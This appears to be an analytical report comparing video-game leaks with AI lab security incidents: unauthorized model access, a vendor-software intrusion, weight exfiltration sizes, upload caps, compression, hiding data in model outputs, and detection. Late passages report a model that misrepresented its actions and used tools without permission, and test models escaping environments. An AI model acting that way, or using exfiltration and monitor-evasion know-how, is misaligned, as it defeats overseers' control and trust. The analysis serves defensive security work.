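Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, backed by documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that somebody in the group could use Mythos in April, but it can't show when they first gained access or everything they did with it.

Bloomberg relied for most of the other details on its source, who seems to have been the contractor whose access the group used, and who therefore had reason to make their own misconduct sound harmless. The source said the group had used Mythos regularly since 7 April, but not for cybersecurity. It used the model for tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the group reportedly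 avoided offensive tasks to escape notice, which is a less innocent reason than lack of interest.

The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. That may be a boast, but if guessing a location worked once, it could have worked again, and Anthropic had more reason to check this claim than any of the others.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. That could be true even if the group's whole story is accurate, because someone who used the model through a vendor's login might never touch Anthropic's internal network. The statement did not cover what the group had asked the model to do.

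According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the group still had access when Bloomberg reported it, which would mean the group had used the model regularly for two weeks without anyone cutting it off. Harris (2026) still described the investigation as open on 27 May in *Anthropic investigation opened after Mythos accessed by Discord group*, and Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings since. Outsiders therefore don't know when the group lost access, how many people had used the model, or whether the claim about other models was true.

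David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. His figure is a reasonable guess, since fifty organisations with forty users each would be two thousand people. But the Discord group reportedly got in through a firm that evaluates models, so a shorter list of Glasswing partners might not have kept it out. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, which does not follow from the Discord group's success. The group relied on having a contractor among its members, although a government could recruit one too.

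### The nearest match to a game leak

Of the known breaches at AI labs, this one most resembles the leak of an unreleased game. The people involved were enthusiasts who wanted to try something before everyone else, and they used access that a partner had for legitimate work. Bloomberg's source said they were "interested in playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them". Axel Gembe gave much the same reason for breaking into Valve.

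Publicity probably helped to attract them. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing for Mythos was "effectively a challenge", like the contests in which hackers compete to break into a target. Game publishers create a similar temptation when they spend years promoting games that the public can't yet play. Anthropic could hardly have kept quiet, since it had to explain to some fifty organisations why they should use the model, but publicly presenting the model as dangerous also gave some people a reason to want it.

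The group had access to Mythos, though, not a copy of it, so its members would lose the model as soon as somebody closed the account. Partners who receive the weights can leak the model itself, and some have done so.

This also changes the intruder's incentive to go public. Arion Kurtaj and CyberLeek got attention by posting their clips, which stayed online for others to copy. Someone who boasts in public about using a secret model is likely to lose access to it, so the Mythos group had good reason to stay quiet and stick to dull requests. A lab can't count on intruders who want to keep using its model to reveal themselves.

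One person with access to Mythos could have done serious harm without telling anyone, because the login the group used to build test websites would presumably also have let someone search other people's software for flaws. The main protection for those people was the group's good intentions, if it had them. It is also awkward that the hobbyists had the model before CISA, the American agency responsible for defending against cyberattacks (Tech Brew, *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did*, 2026).

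### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

A supplier's software can give an intruder access to a company's data even when nobody at the supplier does anything wrong. A note-taking program connected to a company's meetings, for example, may need to read the calendar, store transcripts and post summaries in the workplace chat. It keeps these permissions for as long as it is connected, and an intruder who finds a flaw in the program may be able to read whatever the program can.

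According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report, the cybersecurity startup Cathedral told Anthropic in October 2026 that it had got into the company's internal data and messaging systems. Cathedral, then only months old, was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Its researchers first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, then turned to business programs that Anthropic, like many companies, uses for sales and administration. In less than 12 hours, AI agents found ways to reach meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. The programs' names have been withheld for security reasons.

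The 12 hours reported in headlines exclude the days of failed attempts. Anthropic's own software seems to have held up fairly well, and the weakness was in products it had bought.

Anthropic replied that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners and basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' messages, model outputs, source code or weights. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* gives much the same account. Neither account gives the number of Slack messages Cathedral could read, though those messages may matter more to a lab than the sales records.

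Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. The statement, quoted by Tangermann (2026) in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, doesn't make clear whether that was the day of the alert or the day of the report. "Some" also implies that the monitoring missed the rest. Still, the response was much faster than in the Mythos case, where the group apparently had access for two weeks. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws, and it kept the affected services offline until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

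Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside. Cathedral said in its report that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with normal industry practice, but this does not really answer the complaint about disclosure.

Both companies have a financial interest in how serious the incident appears. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services, and a break-in at a famous AI lab is very good advertising for them. Investors value the company at $1.4 billion, it has raised $160 million, and three federal agencies recently signed contracts with it. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and would like the incident to look minor. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI startup Cognition, has less at stake than either company. He reviewed Cathedral's findings,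 called them serious and thought Anthropic could have done better with its outside software suppliers.

An unnamed Trump administration official told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. The description is unfair to Cathedral, whose founders include a former Pentagon chief data officer, but the worry is reasonable. A foreign intelligence service would have more people and time, and no programme rules to follow.

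### What the work required and what came within reach

| Outside party | What its work seems to have required | What an intruder could reach through it |
|---|---|---|
| Sitel's support engineers, for Okta | Customers' support cases and the ability to start password resets | Two customers' accounts and some pages in Slack and Jira |
| The evaluation contractor, for Anthropic | The models it had agreed to test | Mythos Preview and, by the group's own account, other unreleased models |
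| Mercor, for several AI developers | Data for recruiting people and training models | Personal records and, reportedly, the format of Anthropic's model locations |
| Makers of business software, for Anthropic | Sales, personnel and IT records | Those records, and ways to Slack messages about advanced models |

Okta came closest to matching access to need. It had built its support tool around the engineers' duties, so the intruder got roughly the access an engineer needed on an ordinary day. Okta later reduced what the engineers could see, so they must have had more access than was strictly necessary.

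Evaluators are a harder case, because their job may be to test models that the public can't use yet. A lab that refused all such access would also lose an outside check on its safety claims. But an evaluator normally knows which model it is testing, so the lab can limit the contractor's account to that model and set a date when the access ends. It is not known whether Anthropic had done this at the firm in question, though the group's success suggests that it had not, or that the restriction failed. Labs will have to decide how to limit evaluators' access more often as they bring them further inside their organizations, which Anthropic plans to do with METR's staff.

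Mercor may well have needed the locations of the models its workers used. If so, stricter access rules would not have kept the format of those locations out of the stolen data, and it was safer to assume that outsiders would learn it.

Business software is probably the easiest of these to overlook. A manager at least knows when a contractor joins or leaves, but a program can keep its permissions for years after the person who approved them has moved to another job. A company can limit the harm from a weak vendor by limiting the vendor's access. Sitel was a weak vendor, but its intruder could not change any settings in an Okta customer's account, because Okta had never given Sitel's engineers enough access for a break-in there to be disastrous. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs was therefore too gloomy when he told TechRadar that a company's security "is capped by the weakest vendor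 you integrate with".

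## Copying a game and copying a model: size, time and detection

An intruder who can open a company's files still has to copy them out, and large files take longer. The thefts of code described so far range from about 100 MB for *Half-Life 2*, by Willison's count, to the 1 TB that Lapsus$ claimed to have taken from Nvidia. The weights of a large model can fill more than 1 TB, and a copy with some of the weights missing is far less useful than a complete one, whereas a single folder of code may be useful on its own.

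### From two hours to three years

The size of a model's weights in bytes is its number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bytes used to store each one. Mistral (2026), a French AI company, gives a total of 1.05 trillion parameters for Mistral Large 4, which it released in November. Anyone may download that model, so nobody needs to steal it, but it serves as the example here because closed labs do not publish the sizes of theirs.

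At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 takes up about 1.05 TB, and a thief would need about 2.3 hours to copy it over a 1 Gbit/s connection. At two bytes per parameter, also a common format, both figures double. The model uses only 52 billion of its parameters for each fragment of text it produces, but a thief would still need all of them because different fragments use different parameters.

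| Material | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | Under a cap of 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Half-Life 2* source code | 100 MB | Under a second | 80 seconds | 2.4 hours |
| Microsoft code that Lapsus$ posted | 37 GB | 5 minutes | 8 hours | 37 days |
| Nvidia files that Lapsus$ released | 150 GB | 20 minutes | 33 hours | 150 days |
| Nvidia files that Lapsus$ claimed | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 1,000 days |
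| Mistral Large 4 at one byte per parameter | 1.05 TB | 2.3 hours | 9.7 days | 1,050 days |

The last two rows are nearly the same. If Lapsus$ really copied a terabyte during its week on Nvidia's servers, it averaged about 13 Mbit/s, which many home connections can manage. So a model's size protects it only if the lab limits the outflow of data or watches it closely enough to notice a week of steady copying.

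Estimates of the size of closed models vary widely. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumed 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each for a model like GPT-4, or 3.6 TB. Greenblatt later added a guess to *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), with "very low confidence", that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters, or 100 GB at one byte each. With uploads capped at 1 GB a day, copying the first model would take almost ten years and the second just over three months, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection a given cap offers.

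### Why size protects weights and little else

Greenblatt contrasted weights with what defenders usually protect, such as emails and source code, which are much smaller. Under the daily cap in the table, sending out a page of notes on a training method, perhaps 3,000 characters, would take about a quarter of a second. Source code is larger, but a thief can pick out the useful parts, and sending out all of the *Half-Life 2* code under the same cap would take an afternoon.

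A studio could not easily impose such a cap, because its staff routinely download new builds of many gigabytes. A thief copying one more build looks like a tester doing the same. The studio also has to watch every machine that holds a build, including those of outside firms.

Employees of an AI lab need only an endpoint to use a model, so the weights can stay on the lab's servers. A large file leaving those servers should stand out. Brown and colleagues noted that servers that run a model do little else, which makes their traffic easier to check than an ordinary office network's, though demand varies enough to hide some activity.

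A model exists in fewer copies than a game, but a lab with many customers still has to load it onto a large number of servers, and may also store versions from different stages of training. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and steals a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For Mistral Large 4, each share would be 105 MB, about the size of the *Half-Life 2* code. A per-server limit would have to be extremely low to stop this, so it makes more sense to limit the total data leaving the data centre.

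### Limits on outbound data

Greenblatt proposed capping the total data that could leave the servers running a model. If the cap were low enough, even an attacker who controlled all of those servers could not send the weights out over the network. The cap is simple to enforce because the equipment at the exit only has to count data, not recognise a theft. He gave the proposal about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and about a 60 per cent chance of being a useful defence without such strong guarantees.

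The cap must also leave room for customers' answers, which go out over the same connection. Greenblatt tested his idea on a hypothetical future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth. The books would total about 800 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. If the lab could compress each token to a tenth of a bit, the books would take up about 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. In an experiment with small models, however, his colleague Fabien Roger got only somewhat below one bit per token. At one bit, the books would take up as much space as the weights, so any cap high enough to let the books out would also let the weights out.

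Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described them as "preliminary" and more experimental than the company's other new controls. The company expected to lower the limits over time until a thief could hardly remove the weights unnoticed, and said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Setting the limits had already been useful because the company first had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

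Anthropic also admitted that it still had "exceptions and bypasses" to reduce across its security controls. It did not list them, but one probably allows it to move its own weights to another data centre, a transfer that looks much like a theft for a few hours. The programme was designed to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but did not cover states that single out Anthropic or employees who can already request access to the weights.

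OpenAI has taken similar steps. In 2024 it described restricting outbound traffic and requiring several people to approve access to unreleased weights, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company's internal systems blocked internet connections unless someone had allowed them, and that it had cut part of its infrastructure off from outside networks. Neither account gives a rate limit for the table above.

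*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for data centres that have to withstand the most capable states, went further. It calls for hardware to enforce the cap, so that the cap holds even if nobody notices the attempt. It also says the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Where it isn't, the lab needs other controls. Greenblatt became less optimistic about the method because OpenAI in particular had moved towards smaller models.

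A lab can widen the gap by shrinking its outputs. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more briefly, then compressed the result to about 3 per cent of the original size. They also tried something like the game Twenty Questions. Haiku, a small Claude model, drafted an answer to a problem, asked Opus, a larger one, ten yes-or-no questions about it, and used the one-bit replies to revise the draft. If Haiku ran outside the guarded servers, only those ten bits would have to leave them.

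With this help, Haiku solved between 7 and 72 per cent of the problems that it had first got wrong but Opus could solve, depending on the test. But it solved many of them without Opus. On one set of school maths problems it recovered 23 per cent with Opus's replies and 19 per cent when it answered its own questions, and on a harder maths competition it did better alone. So the ten bits carried less of Opus's ability than the 7 to 72 per cent range implies. The shorter rewrites look more practical for now, though a customer who needs exact wording might object to them.

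### Smaller copies and slower thefts

Thieves can also use compression. Brown and colleagues claimed that an attacker willing to repair the model afterwards with extra training could shrink the weights by a factor of 16 to 100, cutting the time needed for a theft from months to days. Starting from two bytes per parameter, a factor of 16 would reduce Mistral Large 4 to about 131 GB, which would take about 131 days to steal under the daily cap instead of 1,050.

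They also modelled how the length of a theft affects its chance of success. If the defender has the same chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, a thief who needs *T* days escapes with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. At their assumed 0.1 per cent a day, a 1,050-day theft would succeed about 35 per cent of the time and a 131-day theft about 88 per cent. At 1 per cent a day, the longer theft would almost certainly fail, but the shorter one would still succeed about one time in four. A low cap therefore also needs reasonably good monitoring.

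The compression result is so far less alarming than the title suggests. Brown's team ran its full tests on only two small models, and the larger one, with 7 billion parameters, lost nearly a third of its score on a general knowledge test when compressed to about a tenth of its size. That model got much less repair training than the smaller one, which may explain part of the loss. The team's measurements suggest that bigger models compress better, but they did not test how well a large model worked after compression. A lab setting a cap should still assume that a copy could be several times smaller than the model on its servers.

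A patient thief could also hide the data inside the model's ordinary answers without triggering an alarm. To make that harder, Rinberg and colleagues had a separate, trusted server recompute what the model should have written and look for deviations. They estimated that this would lengthen the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200. Their tests used open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than the best closed ones.

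They argued that if a theft takes months or years, the model may no longer be worth having by the end. If training methods kept improving at their average pace from 2012 to 2023, then after 1,050 days others could train an equally good model with about a twentieth of the original computing power. The stolen model would then be of little use to a competitor, but the delay would matter much less to someone who wanted the model for a harmful task it could already do.

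None of these limits applies to someone who carries the weights out of the building, or to a customer or researcher who has received a copy from the lab. A pocket-sized portable drive can hold 1.05 TB.

### How weights have got out

The two best-known leaks of model weights involved copies that a company had chosen to share. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a public download link on the forum 4chan. The files apparently came from someone Meta had approved, or from someone that person had given them to. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or 130 GB at two bytes each, which is less data than Lapsus$ released from Nvidia.

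In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Enthusiasts noticed that it answered much like Mistral's models. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access had leaked an old model. The copy was compressed, and people were soon running it on their own machines, so a smaller copy can still be worth taking.

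Mensch also said that the leaked version carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a copy came from. Brown and colleagues consider such marks the most attractive of the defences they tested, because they require few resources and survive some further training. They didn't test whether a thief who knew about the mark could remove it. A lab could use a watermark to work out which partner or data centre to look at, but not to get the weights back.

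Both leaks are old for this field, and both companies have since released other publicly downloadable models. The leaks still resemble that of a game's review copy more than the break-in at Valve. In each case the recipient had permission to download the files, so an alarm for large transfers would not have detected anything unusual. A lab that gives partners only an endpoint avoids this risk.

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published an update to Claude Code, its coding assistant, that included by mistake a debugging file from which anyone could reconstruct the program's source code, roughly half a million lines. An outside researcher pointed it out on social media, and copies spread within hours. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that the file exposed no customer data or credentials. The file also contained no model weights.

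The debugging file was about 60 MB, smaller than the *Half-Life 2* code. A cap on data leaving the servers that hold the weights would not have stopped it, because it left through the channel Anthropic uses to send software to customers. A check of the package before publication could have caught it. The same mistake with a terabyte of weights is hard to imagine, if only because someone would probably have noticed how long the update was taking.

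### How the victims found out

Detection results are mixed in the cases where somebody took or used material without permission. The table leaves out security researchers, who are expected to report what they find, and the recorder at OpenAI, on which no court has ruled.

| Case | First known sign | Did it come from the people responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Valve, 2003 | A PC behaved oddly, then a private email appeared online | Partly |
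| Nvidia, 2022 | Nvidia has not explained | Unknown |
| Okta, 2022 | An alert about a contractor's account | No |
| Microsoft, 2022 | Threat intelligence about one account | No |
| Rockstar, 2022 | Kurtaj's message in Slack | Yes |
| Google, 2022–23 | Further uploads by Ding | No |
| OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI has not explained | Unknown |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | A link on 4chan | Yes |
| Mistral, 2024 | Files on Hugging Face | Yes |
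| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | A source in the group talked to Bloomberg | Apparently |
| Rockstar, 2026 | CyberLeek's clips | Yes |

In five of the eleven cases, the victim apparently learned of the loss because those responsible made it public or announced it. Valve would be a sixth if whoever posted the email took part in the break-in. Only three companies are known to have first learned of the loss through their own security work, and Google did so about a year and a half after Ding began copying.

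Microsoft did best of the companies that lost code, because threat intelligence (information about what attackers are doing) had already led it to the compromised account, according to iTnews' *'Single account' compromise led to Microsoft's Lapsus$ code leak*. About 37 GB still got out, which would take only five minutes on a fast connection, so a company that notices its source code being stolen may already be too late. A lab with a low cap on how much data can leave the servers holding its weights would have weeks or months to respond.

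The table probably overstates how often thieves give themselves away, because it can't include thefts that nobody announced or noticed. Lapsus$ wanted an audience and a ransom, and the people who posted LLaMA and the Mistral model wanted others to have the files. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service would have none of these motives. If either had received the same copies and kept them private, Meta and Mistral might still not know about the leak.

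## What a thief can do with a stolen game or model

A competitor or spy who kept a stolen copy private would want to use it. Stolen game material has few private uses. A stolen model can be used to write software or look for security flaws, but its value depends on the thief's computing equipment and on how soon equally good models become widely available.

### What works on the first day

Much of what the game thieves took was not playable as stolen. Viewers could only watch Arion Kurtaj's 90 clips, the *Half-Life 2* code would not run until Axel Gembe changed it, and CyberLeek's Xbox build lacked the file that starts the game. An AI thief has a working product with either a complete set of model weights and suitable hardware, or a login to a model's endpoint.

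This comparison slightly understates the value of a stolen game, because it compares parts of a game with a whole model. A person with a playable build has nearly everything a customer pays for. Even so, they can only use it for entertainment, whereas they could use a stolen model to do work.

A thief would first need enough computing power to run a stolen model. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips have about 1.13 TB of memory in total, so one very expensive server could barely hold a model the size of Mistral Large 4, with little memory left for running it. Few individuals own such a server, but companies rent them out by the hour. Fortune (2026) quoted Richard Whaling of the security startup Charlemagne Labs, who guessed in April that Anthropic itself lacked the chips to offer Mythos at scale. Even if he was right, a thief would probably need fewer chips than Anthropic, which has many customers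 to serve, because the thief may be the only user.

Running costs look manageable too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives prices for a long simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens. The attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. These figures use the developers' advertised prices for hardware that many customers share, and a thief with a private server would probably pay more. But the cost would not stop a criminal group, let alone a government.

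Skill may be the bigger obstacle. Spreading a model over many chips takes engineers who have done it before, and a closed model may have an unusual design that no public program can load. Enthusiasts got the leaked Mistral model running quickly partly because public software could already load it. Without such software, the thief would need the lab's own code for running the model or have to write a replacement. Someone like Gembe might well fail at this, but a rival lab, or a state with labs of its own, already employs people who could do it.

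*AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that labs train many of their safeguards into the weights, so a stolen copy might also refuse some requests. But AISI notes that someone who holds the weights can often undo such training easily. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got round this by asking again a few times. The lab's other protections, such as monitoring requests and banning users, work only on requests that pass through its systems. A thief may therefore end up with a more useful model than a paying customer has.

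### How long the head start lasts

Leaked game footage loses most of its value on release day, when everyone can see the game itself. It also doesn't seem to hurt sales much before then. International Business Times' *GTA 6 Sales Smash Records With $3.79 Billion on Day One* reports Take-Two's claim that it sold 32.5 million copies of *Grand Theft Auto VI* before the release, despite the clips from 2022 and that summer. Source code can stay useful longer, because the game's online mode may run for years and the code could help people cheat in it.

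A stolen model loses its value when others catch up. A rough measure of how long this takes is the time until anyone can download an equally good model for free. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average.

Epoch found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests, and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher than the best model on the earlier date.

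If that lag holds, a thief who copies the best public model has about four months before others can download something similar, which makes slow copying much less attractive. Under a limit of 1 GB a day, a closed model as large as Mistral Large 4 would take about 131 days to copy, or slightly over four months, even after sixteenfold compression. A comparable open model might appear before the thief finished.

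The real head start is probably longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* argues that the true gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would make it nearly eight months rather than four, though it notes that its data are imperfect. Epoch also had to leave out models without enough public scores, including some that labs keep private. Its estimate therefore applies least to unreleased models, which may be the ones a thief would prefer to steal.

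The lag also measures only how long open models took to catch up with earlier closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model in that comparison, scored 60. Someone who had just stolen Fable 5 would want to know when an open model would reach 60, which the 3.4-month lag does not measure.

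Estimates of the lag in hacking ability alone are slightly longer. AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It warned that the estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

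In August, Z.ai claimed that the next version of its model, GLM-5.3, found known security flaws more reliably than Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark in the company's own testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a broader comparison that still put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October.

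*AI Security Priorities* warns that an adversary who stole weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage", which is hard to reconcile with any of these estimates. An adversary who was years behind could catch up most of the way by downloading an open model, so stealing a released model's weights would advance them only a few more months. The warning is more plausible for an unreleased model, if the gap between internal and released models is as large as some employees believe.

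A lab may also hold such a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped a launch planned for October. OpenAI had expected the model to need much less human help than GPT-6 Astra, but in internal tests it misrepresented its actions more often and used outside tools without asking. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the base model for further training, so the model is still valuable to the company. OpenAI may yet release it, since Inc. Russia reports that the company spoke of a delay in a statement on 18 November.

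Other models may never be released. Mills reported that month that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. A stolen copy of one of these would not lose its value through a public release, though it would still lose value as rivals' models improved. The thief would also get the faults that kept the model from being released. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, misleads its user more often than its predecessor does, and a thief would not have OpenAI's researchers to notice when it did.

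### Who pays when a model gets out

Valve lost weeks of work and Rockstar had to pay for the clean-up, while the leaks did little to their customers beyond spoiling a surprise. Stealing ordinary software can do wider harm, as when criminals signed malware with certificates stolen from Nvidia. But if someone stole a model that is very good at hacking or biology, people who have never dealt with the lab could suffer most of the harm.

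Attackers can misuse a model in this way without having its weights. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes a case from the company's IPO filing. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had manipulated Claude Code into helping it attack roughly 30 organisations, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic could see this because the requests passed through its own systems, which would not have happened if the group had been running a private copy.

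Open models give some idea of what a person with a model's weights can do. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. There is less public evidence in biology. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could support the development of biological weapons, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. The blocked accounts show some demand, but not that anyone came close to making a weapon.

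Defenders can use strong models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a break-in in 2026, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts this with the view of Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument also applies better to a public release than to a theft, because a hospital can't defend itself with an unreleased model that a thief keeps private.

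A lab has too little incentive to pay for security because much of the harm from a theft falls on outsiders. Suppose that better protection would cut the yearly chance of a theft from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and that a theft would cost the lab $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. These figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real ones. The protection would be worth $80 million a year to the lab (4 per cent of $2 billion) but $880 million to society as a whole. A lab that counted only its own losses would refuse to spend $200 million a year on it, even though society would gain far more than that. A studio has much less of this problem because it bears most of the loss itself.

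Courts could make a lab pay for some of the harm. In Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, Nvidia head Jensen Huang calls the civil and criminal liability labs would face for damage "incredible". He sells the labs their chips and was dismissing calls for regulation, but Anthropic considers the threat real enough to warn investors about it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also conceded it might not be able to insure itself adequately. A victim would first have to show that the attacker used a stolen model and which lab had lost it. It is also uncertain how far a court would hold a lab responsible for a thief's crimes, and damages could exceed what the lab can pay.

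Reputation also gives labs a reason to be careful, but a weaker one than it seems. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any lab could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If so, a careless lab shares the damage from its own failure with its rivals, however much they have spent on guards and hardware keys.

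Some labs spend more than this reasoning would suggest. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security, which must have been expensive if the delay was long. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers had committed to protecting weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others had made no public commitments.

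Legislators could narrow the gap by attaching duties to the theft itself. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, counts the unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident", so a theft would matter legally before anyone had traced an attack to it. The rule would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, though the company is about to raise money from the public and may have mixed reasons for proposing it.

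### Teenagers and states

The known game thieves stood to gain admiration, a payment or buyers for a token by telling people what they had. A state that stole a model to use it would have reason to keep the theft secret, because a lab that learned of it could tighten its security and warn likely targets.

States have reasons to try to steal AI labs' secrets. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a few lines of code held "algorithmic secrets" worth $100 million. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice*. He was asking for the American government's help at the time, and he was stating a belief rather than describing a case he knew of.

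A state might want the weights for a different reason, which is to use a leading model for as long as it likes without the lab seeing its requests. Its hackers can already open accounts under false names, and they can download open models that are only months behind. But one group's misuse of Claude Code in 2025 showed that a lab may be watching its accounts.

In 2022, Kurtaj, a 17-year-old using a hotel television, got into Rockstar's Slack, so getting in was no harder than a teenager could manage. A state could have done the same, if only by hiring someone like him or buying the same passwords. This doesn't show that a foreign intelligence service can get into anything, but a lab should assume that a state can do whatever a teenager has managed at the lab or its suppliers.

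The teenagers' break-ins don't show that a state could take the weights. The teenagers accessed chat, source code and footage, which companies share widely among their staff, and no known case shows one of them getting past a cap on outgoing data or a second employee's approval. The public also hears mostly about the attempts that worked. As a hypothetical example, if a hundred attackers each tried twenty companies and one attempt in two hundred succeeded, there would be ten break-ins to report and 1,990 failures that hardly anyone heard of. Anyone who judged companies' defences by those ten break-ins would badly underrate them.

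States differ from teenage hackers in more than funding. An intelligence service that worries about diplomatic trouble might avoid methods as noisy as those of Kurtaj and Lapsus$. But it can also do things that no teenager can. CBS News lists some that Anthropic described to investors, including applicants who get jobs under false identities and outsiders who pressure employees to share sensitive data. Hardware keys, which worked well against Lapsus$, would not help against someone the company had hired and given a key.

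The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It treats leaks separately, which presumably covers LLaMA and the Mistral model. The lack of documented thefts is fairly good evidence that no thief like CyberLeek has had a lab's most valuable weights, because such a person would have told everyone. It is much weaker evidence that no state has had them, because a state would have kept quiet. Labs may also lose control of a model without a thief. Tom's Hardware notes that unreleased models under test broke out of their test environments in 2026.

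### Getting it back

A lab can cut off an intruder's access to an endpoint, but the intruder keeps whatever the model has already written. Cooking advice would do no harm, but the intruder could still use a list of unknown flaws in hospital software after the lab cancelled the login.

Nobody can recall copied weights. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, is an image generator released with public weights. People later discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model eventually disappeared from its official source but still circulates widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

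Takedowns can still help when a thief posts what he has. Each removal of CyberLeek's clips made the footage a little harder to find, even though new clips followed. That may be enough for a studio, which mainly wants to keep the surprise for most of its audience until release, but not for a lab, because a handful of remaining copies of a model could do most of the damage. A lab has an advantage if the model is very large, because running it requires rented or specialised servers. The companies that own those servers might cut off a customer if a watermark or some other clue revealed that the model was stolen. A government with its own data centres could run the model without relying on those companies.

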